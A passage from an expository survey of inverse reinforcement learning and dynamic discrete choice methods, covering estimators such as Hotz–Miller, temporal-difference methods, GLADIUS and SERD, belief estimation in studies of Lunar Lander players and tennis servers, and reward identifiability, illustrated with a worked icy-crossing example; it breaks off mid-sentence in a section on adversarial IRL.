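Using counted frequencies, however, makes the estimates more sensitive to noise. If an agent took some action once in 20 visits to a state, the estimated frequency is 5%, but the true one could easily be 1% or 15%, and the error spreads to the estimated value of every state that leads there. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by replacing the counted frequencies with those the fitted model predicts and repeating the fit. If the repetitions converge, they give the nested fixed point estimate.

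The estimator still needs P, and Kang points out that the estimator therefore only moves the difficulty from computation to data, because the number of observations needed to estimate P well also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Temporal-difference estimators

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, remove the separate estimate of P. They use temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that updates the value of one state from the value of the next. The feature totals satisfy

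h(s, a) = f(s, a) + β × (average of h(s′, a′)),

where f(s, a) holds the features of the current step and the average runs over what happens next. Hotz and Miller's estimator calculates the average from an estimate of P. A temporal-difference estimator takes it straight from the rows of the log.

Suppose an agent took some action ten times, and that seven times it led to a situation where h is 5 and three times to one where h is 15. An analyst who estimates P first gets probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and therefore an average of 8. Averaging the ten recorded values directly also gives 8. If f is 1 and β is 0.9, both methods give an h for this action of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

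When states are continuous, hardly any two rows start from the same state, so the method needs a way to share information between similar ones. Adusumilli and Eckardt propose two. The first approximates h by a weighted sum of basis functions φ, such as powers and products of the state variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in an earlier draft of the paper, give the weights in closed form:

ω = (E[φ(φ − βφ′)ᵀ])⁻¹ E[φ f],

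where E averages over the log, φ holds the basis functions at the current step and φ′ holds them at the next. The whole calculation inverts one matrix with as many rows as there are basis functions. If the states are discrete and every state and action has its own basis function, the result is numerically identical to the standard estimator of the Hotz–Miller kind.

Their second method, *approximate value iteration*, starts with a guess at h. It calculates f + β × h(s′, a′) for every row, fits a regression that predicts this number from the current state and action, uses the regression as the new guess and repeats. The regression can use almost any prediction method, including random forests and neural networks.

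In simulations of firms deciding whether to enter a market, with five continuous state variables, the new estimators had about a tenth of the average squared error of methods that divide the states into bins. But the simulated firms knew the true dynamics, so the result doesn't show how well the estimators work when agents have mistaken beliefs.

Kang warns that temporal-difference updates can diverge when they follow one reference action from state to state but the log contains a different mix of states. In Kang's two-state example, the estimate grows without limit although the true value is zero. Adusumilli and Eckardt's formula instead follows the recorded actions, and they prove that the matrix can be inverted as long as β is below 1 and no basis function is redundant. The true h may not be a weighted sum of the chosen basis functions, in which case the formula returns only an approximation.

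An analyst who works without an explicit P still assumes rational expectations. In the example with ten rows, the average still includes the 0.7 and 0.3, which come from what happened, not from what the agent expected. The analyst may also need P later to predict behaviour under changed conditions, as Adusumilli and Eckardt acknowledge, although the dynamics are then often new ones that the log would not have supplied.

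### GLADIUS

GLADIUS, the algorithm in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025), also requires neither first-stage choice frequencies nor a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It trains one neural network to estimate Q(s, a) and another to estimate the average soft value of the next state. It fits Q to make the recorded choices likely and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for one "anchor" action in each state, whose reward the analyst must know in advance.

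It is hard to measure how badly a candidate Q violates that equation, because each row shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.9 and to one worth −40 with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting and any immediate reward, the correct Q is −4. Yet the squared gap between −4 and the value of the next state is 16 in nine rows out of ten and 1,296 in the tenth, an average of 144. Since Q is correct, all of this comes from the variance of the outcome. Training that minimised the squared gap could reduce it by moving the values of the two next states closer together, which would make the rare bad outcome seem less bad than the agent considers it.

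GLADIUS uses the second network to correct for this. That network learns the average, −4, so its remaining squared error estimates the variance, and the algorithm subtracts it. After training, the reward is Q minus the discounted average value of the next state.

Kang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the correct Q if the networks are flexible enough to represent it, with a sampling error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. They report that the procedure matched or outperformed existing methods on simulated bus-engine data, including a version with very many states.

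The methods compare as follows. All of them assume logit choices and rational expectations.

| Method | Separate estimate of P? | How it handles the future | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Yes | Solves the decision problem again for every trial reward | Few enough states to list |
| Hotz–Miller | Yes | Solves linear equations once | Reliable choice frequencies in every state |
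| Linear temporal-difference | No | Inverts one small matrix | Basis functions that can approximate the totals |
| Approximate value iteration | No | Repeats a regression | Regressions that converge, and a suitable prediction method |
| GLADIUS | No | Penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation | A known reward for one action in each state, and flexible enough networks |

### The coverage problem

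No method in the table can make up for missing evidence about actions that nobody took, and even when a few agents took an action, the estimate may be poor. Suppose 1,000 walkers with identical preferences each pass the icy road once, with p = 0.1, D = 40 and σ = 1. About 119 cross, and 12 of those fall. The first stage estimates p as 12/119, or about 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.054.

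The choices determine p × D far more precisely, at about 4 ± 0.2, because all 1,000 walkers made a choice. But the analyst has to divide by p to get D. With p × D held at 4, D is about 26 if p is 0.154 and about 87 if p is 0.046. The 881 walkers who took the detour contributed nothing to the estimate of p.

Zurcher's log did not have this problem. Buses accumulate miles whether or not he replaces their engines, so every month provided data on mileage. Walkers who avoid the ice produce no data about it, so the more walkers dread a fall, the less data there is. The table keeps p at 0.1 and varies D.

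| D | Share who cross | Crossings per 1,000 walkers | Falls per 1,000 walkers | Walkers needed for 119 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 500 | 50 | 238 |
| 40 | 11.9% | 119 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 1.8% | 18 | 1.8 | 6,600 |
| 80 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 355,000 |

With D = 80, so few walkers cross the ice that a log of 1,000 walkers has a 78% chance of containing no falls. If such a log contains two or three safe crossings, the first stage estimates p as zero. The second stage then cannot explain the detours, because crossing appears to save two minutes at no risk, and the model predicts that 88% of walkers will cross, whatever D is.

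Temporal-difference estimators and GLADIUS have the same gap, because they average over successor states and the log contains none for an action that nobody took. A neural network will still return a number for that action, but it extrapolates from the training data, which may cover only dry pavements.

### Penalties for poorly covered states

The gap becomes more dangerous when a planner uses the estimated dynamics to choose actions. The planner searches for the highest value, and some of the highest values exist only because the estimate is wrong. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a central difficulty for two-stage offline IRL ("offline" means that the algorithm has a fixed log and can't try actions out). These methods repeatedly compute a policy within the estimated dynamics and compare it with the log, so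 a policy that exploits errors in the dynamics also distorts the fitted reward.

Errors in the dynamics also accumulate over time. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert's. The bound multiplies the error in imitating the expert's choices by 1/(1 − β), and a term for the error in the dynamics by roughly 1/(1 − β)². At β = 0.99 these factors are 100 and about 10,000.

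The usual remedy is a pessimistic penalty, which reduces the reward for states and actions that the log covers poorly. A simple version subtracts λ/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the log, where the analyst chooses λ. Suppose a robot guide learns from a log with three safe crossings and no falls. Without a penalty, it values crossing at −1 and the detour at −3, so it leads people onto the ice. With λ = 5, the penalty is 2.9, which lowers the value of crossing to −3.9, and the guide takes the detour. With λ = 3, the penalty is 1.7 and the guide still crosses. Practical methods use more elaborate measures of uncertainty, but Wei and colleagues note that it is difficult to design a penalty that reliably detects unfamiliar situations.

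A penalty can protect the people following the robot without improving the estimate of D, and it may make that estimate worse. In the log with 119 crossings, λ = 5 gives a penalty of 0.46. If the fitting procedure includes this penalty in the value of crossing, a term that reflects the analyst's lack of data accounts for part of the walkers' caution. That leaves only 3.54 of the original 4 for p × D to account for, and the estimate of D falls from 40 to about 35.

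Other methods replace the penalty with a worst case, training the policy against the most harmful dynamics still consistent with the log. Three safe crossings are compatible, at the 95% level, with any p up to 0.63, so a guide that assumes the worst would stay off the ice for any D above about 3. This avoids designing a penalty, but it treats a harmless path that nobody had reason to use the same as a dangerous one that everybody avoided. Wei and colleagues get similar caution by estimating the expert's reward and beliefs together, so that the detours count as evidence about the ice.

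## Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Suppose the walkers from the icy crossing also pass a second icy road, where the walking times and the harm from a fall are the same. The log for this road covers 64 walkers, of whom three crossed safely and 61 took the detour. Counting outcomes puts the chance of a fall at zero, but three safe crossings are too few to rule out a chance as high as 0.63.

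The detours narrow this range considerably. Their log odds are log(61/3) = 3.01, which equals p × D − 2 when σ is 1, so p × D is 5.01. If D is already known to be 40 from the first crossing, p is 5.01/40 = 0.125, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.15. People who mind a fall this much and avoid the road 95.3% of the time must think that about one crossing in eight ends in a fall.

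This calculation doesn't use what happened to the three walkers who crossed. If all 64 had taken the detour, the log would contain no outcomes from the ice, but the walkers' choices would still imply a p of at least 0.126 at the 95% level. Two-stage estimation ignores this evidence because it fixes its estimate of the dynamics before using any choices.

However, 0.125 is the walkers' estimate of the chance of a fall, and it is the real chance only if they judge the ice correctly. The value of D depends on the same assumption, because the analyst got 40 by dividing a p × D of 4 by the fall rate of 0.1 among people who used the first crossing.

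### What a false belief does to the estimates

Suppose the walkers are wrong about the first crossing. They believe that p is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, and a fall is only as bad for them as losing 10 minutes (D = 10). Their believed p × D is still 4, so 88.1% of them take the detour, and 10% of the people who cross fall. Walkers who knew that p was 0.1 and had a D of 40 would produce the same log. An analyst who assumes rational expectations will therefore conclude that these walkers mind falling four times as much as they really do.

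| | Analyst's model | The walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Believed p at the first crossing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 40 | 10 |
| Share taking the detour | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Believed p at the second road | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Share taking the detour after a trusted sign gives p as 1 in 10 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Falls per 1,000 walkers after the sign | 12 | 73 |
| Better route for a robot guide that knows the real p | Detour | Cross |

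Once the sign is up, most of the walkers start crossing, and falls rise sixfold. The analyst expected no change, because in the model the walkers already know the information on the sign. The same error makes the analyst's estimate of the believed p for the second road a quarter of what the walkers actually believe. The analyst is right only that the walkers consider the second road 1.25 times as risky as the first.

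### Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, proposed a method, SERD for short, that in principle keeps the walkers' beliefs apart from the facts. It has three sets of parameters. One set, θ_R, holds the weights of the reward, θ_A describes the agent's subjective dynamics, and θ_T describes the real dynamics. The log-likelihood of the log is

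Σ log π(a | s; θ_R, θ_A) + Σ log P(s′ | s, a; θ_T),

where both sums run over its rows. The choices depend on what the agent wants and believes, and the outcomes depend on the real dynamics. SERD searches for the parameters that make the total as large as possible by repeatedly moving them in the direction in which it rises fastest.

To find that direction, the algorithm needs the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to each parameter. Under the logit rule with σ = 1, this is the derivative of Q(s, a) minus the average derivative over all the actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them. Write dQ for the derivative of Q, and likewise dr and dP. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations gives

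dQ(s, a) = dr(s, a) + β × Σ dP(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) dQ(s′, a′),

where P is the subjective dynamics. The dr term is the parameter's direct effect on the reward. The term with dP covers changes in belief: moving probability from one next state to another changes the value of the action by the difference between their soft values. The last term adds the effects on all later decisions.

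At the crossing there are no later decisions. A safe crossing leads to a state worth 0 and a fall to one worth −D. A small increase in the believed p moves probability from the former to the latter, so Q for crossing changes at the rate −D. An increase in D changes it at the rate −p. Added up over 1,000 mornings with 119 crossings, the derivatives of the log-likelihood are

for p: D × (predicted crossings − 119)

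for D: p × (predicted crossings − 119).

If the model predicts too many crossings, raising either parameter improves the fit. But once p × D reaches 4, whatever the separate values are, both derivatives are zero and the search stops. A search in small steps from p = 0.1 and D = 20 ends near p = 0.2 and D = 20, while one from p = 0.1 and D = 10 ends near p = 0.4 and D = 10. So when beliefs are left free, how much the walkers appear to mind falling depends on where the search starts.

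The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the dynamics by counting transitions, and use the result as the starting point.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations under the current reward and subjective dynamics, and compute the policy by the logit rule.
3. Solve the equation for dQ. It is linear, so a computer can solve it directly, or it can substitute repeatedly as for the values themselves.
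4. Add up the derivatives over the whole log, including those for the recorded transitions, and move all the parameters a small step.
5. Return to step 2 until the parameters stop changing.

Herman and colleagues prove that the repeated substitution in step 3 always converges to a single answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the search as a whole finds the right parameters.

### The forest experiment

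Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a simulated traveller crossing a landscape made from a satellite image divided into squares. The traveller could stay put or try to move north, east, south or west. On open ground a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the traveller to the left or right of the intended direction. In the forest it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise had a random result. The reward favoured bright squares, which were mostly roads, and above all the goal. The traveller therefore had to weigh a short cut through the forest against a longer but more reliable route.

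A traveller who prefers the longer route around a forest provides little data about moving through it. But each decision to go around is evidence that forest moves are unreliable, just as the detours were evidence about the ice. SERD could use this evidence, whereas the two methods it was compared with estimated the dynamics from transition counts. Estimation was also easier because all forest squares shared the same dynamics, as did all open squares, which left only 45 transition parameters.

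SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than the other methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and its estimated dynamics were closer to the real ones. It also predicted behaviour best when Herman and colleagues applied the fitted reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

In this experiment, however, the traveller knew the real dynamics, and the algorithm assumed this by setting θ_A equal to θ_T. Doing the same at the crossing would mean using a single p to explain both the choices and the falls. With 12 falls in 119 crossings, the derivative for p would gain the terms 12/p − 107/(1 − p), which cancel only at about 0.10. The search would then settle on a D of about 40, even for the walkers whose real D is 10. Herman and colleagues' experiment shows that choices improve estimates of the dynamics when agents know those dynamics and follow the logit rule. It doesn't test whether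 SERD can detect a mistaken belief, and they left the comparison of beliefs with reality to future work.

### A weight on accurate beliefs

SERD also has to solve for the value of every state, so it suits only small problems. Wei and colleagues describe several attempts to avoid this limitation. Kwon and colleagues, for example, first trained a policy on many environments with known settings, then used it to infer which settings an agent believed its environment had. This method works only if the analyst knows the range of possible environments beforehand.

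Wei and colleagues developed a method for larger problems that also allows for degrees of trust in the expert's beliefs. They choose the reward and the subjective dynamics P̂ to maximise the average over the log of

log π(a | s) + λ × log P̂(s′ | s, a).

The second part measures how well the beliefs attributed to the expert predict the recorded outcomes. Its weight, λ, reflects how accurate the analyst thinks those beliefs are. At λ = 0, the beliefs only have to explain the expert's choices. A very large λ forces them to match the recorded outcomes. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula used in the forest experiment, where the same dynamics describe both the expert's beliefs and the recorded outcomes.

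The effect of λ is easiest to see when the reward is known. Suppose an analyst knows that D is 10 and has a log of 1,000 walkers, of whom 119 crossed and 12 of those fell. A believed p of 0.4 best fits the walkers' choices, while a p of 0.10 best fits the outcomes.

| λ | Estimated belief about p | Predicted share who cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 24% |
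| 100 | 0.15 | 61% |
| Very large | 0.10 | 73% |

Only 11.9% of the walkers crossed, so the analyst would see from the bad predictions at high λ that these walkers are mistaken. If D is unknown, the analyst gets no such warning, because every combination with p × D = 4 explains the choices equally well. Even a tiny positive λ then moves p all the way to 0.10 and D to about 40, and the fit is perfect. Wei and colleagues show that, in general, adjusting the reward can offset any change in the dynamics and leave behaviour the same. They say that their weight alleviates this problem only "to some extent".

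### Why a high weight leads to worst-case planning

With a high λ, the method assumes that anything the expert never tried would have turned out badly. This follows from the likelihood. As in the fitting of a reward by maximum causal entropy, most of the terms cancel when we add up the log-probabilities of the choices along the expert's path. With σ = 1 and later steps discounted, this leaves

(expert's total reward) − V(start) + (prediction gap).

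The prediction gap compares the value of the next states the expert supposedly expected with the value of the states that followed. A high λ makes the subjective dynamics accurate wherever the log has data, so the gap is close to zero. The dynamics then affect the likelihood only through V(start), the value an agent could expect to achieve under them, and lowering V(start) raises the likelihood. The algorithm can't change the dynamics of actions the expert took, because those have to match the log, so it lowers V(start) by making all the other actions look worse.

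Suppose D is 10 and all 1,000 walkers took the detour. If p were 0.1, crossing would be the better choice and each detour would have a probability of 0.27. If p were 1, each detour would have a probability of 0.9997. No recorded outcome contradicts p = 1, so the estimate rises to 1, and a robot guide planning with it will stay off the ice.

Wei and colleagues turned this into two algorithms. Both simulate the results of the learner's actions and adjust the reward and the dynamics to make those results worse. *BM-IRL*, the more general version, also simulates the results of the expert's actions and adjusts the reward and the dynamics to make those better. *RM-IRL*, a simplification for high λ, takes the expert's path from the log instead and does not adjust the dynamics to make the expert's results better.

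Written out in full, their bound on the performance gap between learner and expert is

ε₁/(1 − β) + β × (C + 1) × R × √(2ε₂)/(1 − β)².

Here ε₁ is the imitation error, and ε₂ is the divergence between the real and estimated dynamics, averaged over what the expert did. R bounds the reward per step, and C is the largest ratio of how often the learner takes an action in a given state to how often the expert does. If the learner steps onto ice that the expert never touched, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound is loose even in good conditions. With β = 0.99, R = 1 and C = 1, mistaking a probability of 0.100 for 0.104 at every step makes the second term about 260, although no two policies could differ by more than 200. The formula gives a good reason to estimate the dynamics accurately, but it can't be used to certify that a particular learner is safe.

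Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ in a five-by-five grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the goal, which should have been 1 for the far corner. With λ at 0.001, the method gave that corner only 0.21 and spread the rest over squares much further away. The estimated beliefs also included diagonal moves, which the grid didn't allow and which mostly pointed towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the corner got more than 0.4 and there were fewer impossible moves. A two-stage method gave the corner 0.36. When λ is so low that the accuracy of beliefs counts for almost nothing, the method can explain an expert's progress by optimism instead of by a preference for the goal.

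They then tried both algorithms on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each algorithm learned the reward from ten expert runs and the dynamics from a larger set of recorded movements, which came in three levels of quality. At least one of the new algorithms did best in six of the nine combinations of robot and data quality, and the new algorithms came very close to the best in two others. They clearly lost in the ninth, where the recorded movements covered little of what the experts did and worst-case planning may have been too cautious. BM-IRL usually did better than RM-IRL but was less stable in training.

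These results measure how well the robots moved, so they show that the pessimism is useful for control, but not whether the method can recover an expert's reward or mistaken beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the question of how to choose λ-like assumptions for biased human experts to future work.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

An analyst who knows what people want can infer what they believe from their choices, as at the second road. Golub and colleagues used this approach in 2013 for people operating brain–machine interfaces, on tasks with simple linear dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) extended it to more complicated physics. Their method first estimates people's subjective dynamics from tasks with known goals, then holds those dynamics fixed while inferring what the same people want in other tasks.

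Reddy and colleagues' algorithm searches for subjective dynamics and soft values that make the recorded actions likely, and penalizes violations of the soft Bellman equation. A single task isn't enough, because if someone always heads for the same door, every step is consistent with a belief that any action leads straight to it. With many doors, the same beliefs about movement have to explain trips in different directions. They also tried restricting beliefs to outcomes that some action could produce, so that a person might confuse left with right but wouldn't expect to fly.

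In a simulated grid world where the users had false beliefs, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards. A variant of SERD that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than a random policy, but much worse than a method that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. This comparison tests SERD on the problem that the forest experiment avoided. It isn't quite fair, because only the last method had those tasks, but it shows that the extra information is valuable.

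### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known rewards. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, determine the game's physics, and the algorithm searched for settings under which the players' actions would have made more sense.

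The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The fitted physics ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with that impression, since everything falls more gently in a slower game.

Reddy and colleagues used the fitted beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player chose an action, a program calculated where the spacecraft would have gone under the physics the player believed in. It then took the action that came closest to that result in the real game. The program therefore needed an estimate of what the player expected to happen next, but not of where the player wanted to land.

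With this help, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18, and the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly.

The players' real beliefs are unknown, so nobody could check the fitted beliefs against them. Reddy and colleagues instead take the success of the assistance as evidence that the estimates were accurate. But a player who understands gravity perfectly and reacts too slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is, and would also benefit from a program that slows things down. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Whether the players have mistaken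 beliefs or some other limitation may not matter for assistance within the game, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to teach them the game's physics.

### Professional tennis serves

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the beliefs of tennis players, who have much more practice and much more at stake. One player serves for a whole game, and the first player to have at least four points and a lead of two wins it. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and gets a second serve if the first one misses. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server wants only to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

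The main analysis covers ten pairings of top players on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing. For each serve direction, it estimates the chance that the serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the point. It lets both chances vary with the score and the directions of recent serves.

Tennis players vary their serves to stay unpredictable. In equilibrium, all three serve directions must give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would do better to use the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances often differed. They calculated that Rafael Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, could have won about 92% by choosing the best direction every time if Djokovic hadn't adapted. Djokovic presumably would have adapted, and Anderson and colleagues expect such gains might disappear quickly in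 practice.

To explain these choices, Anderson and colleagues fitted logit models in which servers act on their own beliefs about the chances. The estimated noise scale was close to zero, so random errors explained little of the variation in direction. The models instead accounted for it with distorted beliefs, under which the three directions looked almost equally good. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players optimised well but were wrong about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

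The estimated beliefs also depend on how far ahead servers are assumed to plan. Rust, a co-author, had earlier faced the same question about how far ahead Zurcher planned when replacing bus engines. The table compares the share of service games that players won with the shares that their estimated beliefs imply.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Implied by beliefs, if the server plans for the whole game | Implied by beliefs, if the server plans for the current point |
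|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 71% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 72% | 85% |

Servers who plan for the whole game would have to be strangely pessimistic to serve as these players do. If they plan only for the current point, their beliefs imply realistic results overall and are wrong mainly about the differences between serve directions. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, planning for the point fitted best for four of the ten pairings, planning for the single serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. An unrestricted description of the choices fitted the other two better than any of these models.

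The method probably makes the players look better informed than they are. It fits the same 32 parameters to both the choices and the outcomes of the serves, so the outcomes pull the estimated beliefs towards the truth. Fitting both with the same parameters corresponds to λ = 1 in the method of Wei and colleagues.

Rawat and Rust point out that the study needed restrictions on the form of the beliefs as well as a known reward. The crossing example shows why if we allow two kinds of accident. Suppose a bruise counts as 10 minutes of harm and a broken hip as 250. A walker whose expected harm is 4 minutes might expect a bruise on 40% of crossings and never a broken hip, or a broken hip on 1.6% and never a bruise. An analyst who knew both harm values still could not tell which of these the walker believed.

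Other researchers dispute that players are making a mistake. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction. Anderson and colleagues reply that pooling serves hides differences that depend on where the previous serves went. In their own data, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings when they accounted for recent serve directions, but for only two when they ignored them. The evidence for false beliefs depends heavily on how the model accounts for a player's recent serves.

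The assumption that players care only about winning may also be wrong. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk servers take. A riskier serve misses more often but is harder to return. Many players serve more cautiously than they would if they wanted only to win points, which Dupuy attributes to a preference for winning points through rallies. The estimated preference was positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically significant for 76 of those. Without this preference, a player's share of service points won would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which Dupuy calculates would add $33,000 to expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

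Anderson and colleagues fixed the reward and attributed departures from the best strategy to false beliefs, whereas Dupuy assumed that players know their chances and attributed departures to what they enjoy. The studies concern different decisions, direction and risk, so both could be right. But a player who overestimates how often a hard second serve misses would also serve too cautiously, and that mistake would count as enjoyment of rallies in Dupuy's model.

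## What recorded choices leave undetermined

The disputes about tennis serves arise partly because nobody knows what the players believe or how they choose. Suppose instead we knew that agents understood the real dynamics and followed the logit rule exactly, with a known noise scale. Even an infinite record of their choices would not *identify* their reward, meaning determine it uniquely.

Rust's model of the bus engines had 90 mileage bins and two actions. A policy for it consists of 90 numbers, the probability of replacing the engine in each bin. An unrestricted reward has 180 numbers, one for each action in each bin. The dynamics add 16,020 more, because each of those 180 combinations has 89 free probabilities, and the discount factor adds one. The policy's 90 probabilities are too few to determine all 16,201 of these unknowns.

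The recorded transitions give the dynamics, and analysts usually assume a discount factor. That still leaves 180 rewards to infer from 90 choice probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, in general, the log leaves one number undetermined for every state.

### Potential shaping

Under the logit rule, σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives

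r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The log supplies π and P, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V is consistent with the recorded behaviour. If we assign an arbitrary number V(s) to each state and calculate r from the formula, then Q(s, a) equals σ log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) equals V(s). The arbitrary numbers therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equations for this r. Those equations have only one solution, so an agent with this reward behaves exactly as recorded.

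Any two rewards that fit the same log differ by a term of the form

β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s),

where h is any function of the state. Adding such a term is called *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It works like a deposit scheme. The agent pays h(s) on leaving a state and receives h(s′), discounted by one step, on arriving in the next. Each receipt cancels the following payment, so over a whole history only the first payment, h at the starting state, remains. Every policy loses that same amount, and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

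The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward σ log π(a | s). P and β then disappear from the formula, so an agent with this reward would behave as recorded under any dynamics and with any discount factor. Rust could reject the model of Zurcher as short-sighted only because he had restricted the running cost to a few simple curves. With an unrestricted reward, the short-sighted and forward-looking models would both have fitted perfectly.

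Other choice models leave similar ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses it for optimal agents, for maximum causal entropy and for the version of the logit rule that Bayesian IRL uses. In each case, more than one reward typically fits. Optimal agents leave the most ambiguity, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much.

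### The handrail

Shaping is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. A shaped reward fitted to states and actions includes the term Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′), which averages h over next states under the old dynamics. If the dynamics change, the reward still adds this old average at each step, but the value of h it subtracts at the next step depends on the state the agent reaches under the new dynamics, so the two no longer cancel on average.

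At the icy crossing, p is 0.1, D is 40 and σ is 1, and 88.1% of walkers take the detour. The reward log π assigns −0.13 to the detour, −2.13 to crossing and 0 to a fall. It fits the recorded choices perfectly, but it assigns the whole expected harm of falling to stepping onto the ice.

Now the council installs a handrail that cuts p to 0.01, and the walkers know it. Under their true reward, crossing is worth −1 − 0.01 × 40 = −1.4, against −3 for the detour, so only 16.8% will take the detour. The reward log π still predicts 88.1%, because it includes no penalty for falls.

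Many other rewards lie between and beyond these two. The table divides the penalty for crossing, measured in minutes, between the harm of a fall and a dislike of walking on ice. All four walkers have accurate beliefs and follow the logit rule.

| Harm of a fall (D) | Dislike of the ice itself | Detours as recorded | Detours with the handrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −2 (enjoys it) | 88.1% | 3.2% |
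| 40 | 0 | 88.1% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| 0 | 4 | 88.1% | 88.1% |

An IRL method with a sufficiently flexible reward may return any of these. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of a set of policies, then for any log, fitting the reward is equivalent to fitting the policy directly. In that case IRL is equivalent to imitation learning, and its predictions for new dynamics have no better basis than those of imitation learning.

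### Anchor actions and restricted rewards

Economists usually deal with this by naming an *anchor action* in each state, whose reward they claim to know already. This supplies one number per state, which is exactly what the log lacks. For an anchor action a₀, the formula for the reward rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − σ log π(a₀ | s) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

These are linear equations in which only V is unknown. Solving them gives V, and the original formula then gives the reward of every other action. GLADIUS relies on the same assumption.

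The detour can serve as the anchor at the kerb, with a reward of −3. V is then −3 + 0.13 = −2.87, and the total value of crossing is −2.13 − 2.87 = −5. To divide the −5 between the ice and the fall, the analyst needs the value of having fallen. But a walker who has fallen has no choice to make, so the only anchor there is the harm of the fall, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. Anchors suit problems in which every state offers a way out whose value is already known.

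Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". A wrong anchor still fits the recorded choices perfectly, so an analyst can't detect the error from the data. An analyst who assigned zero reward to having fallen would predict 88.1% detours with the handrail, the same figure as when log π is used as the reward.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the rewards left undetermined by recorded choices can be determined if, in each state, a weighted average of the rewards across actions is known, along with its weights. A second dataset that includes recorded rewards could supply that average.

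The other common restriction is to use a formula with few parameters. All the earlier calculations in the crossing example used one, which assumes that walkers care only about time and falls. This assumption rules out every row of the table except the second in advance. If some walkers also dislike ice, the estimate of D is too high.

### Adversarial IRL

Roboticists have tried assuming that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action, a restriction that needs no known rewards. Fu and colleagues used it in 2018 in *adversarial IRL*, which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The policy generates behaviour, and the discriminator learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. The policy learns to make its steps harder to tell apart from the expert's.

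An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, placed no restriction on the discriminator's form. Rawat and Rust explain that its output then depends on how often the expert visits each state, which in turn depends on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues instead built the discriminator around the expression

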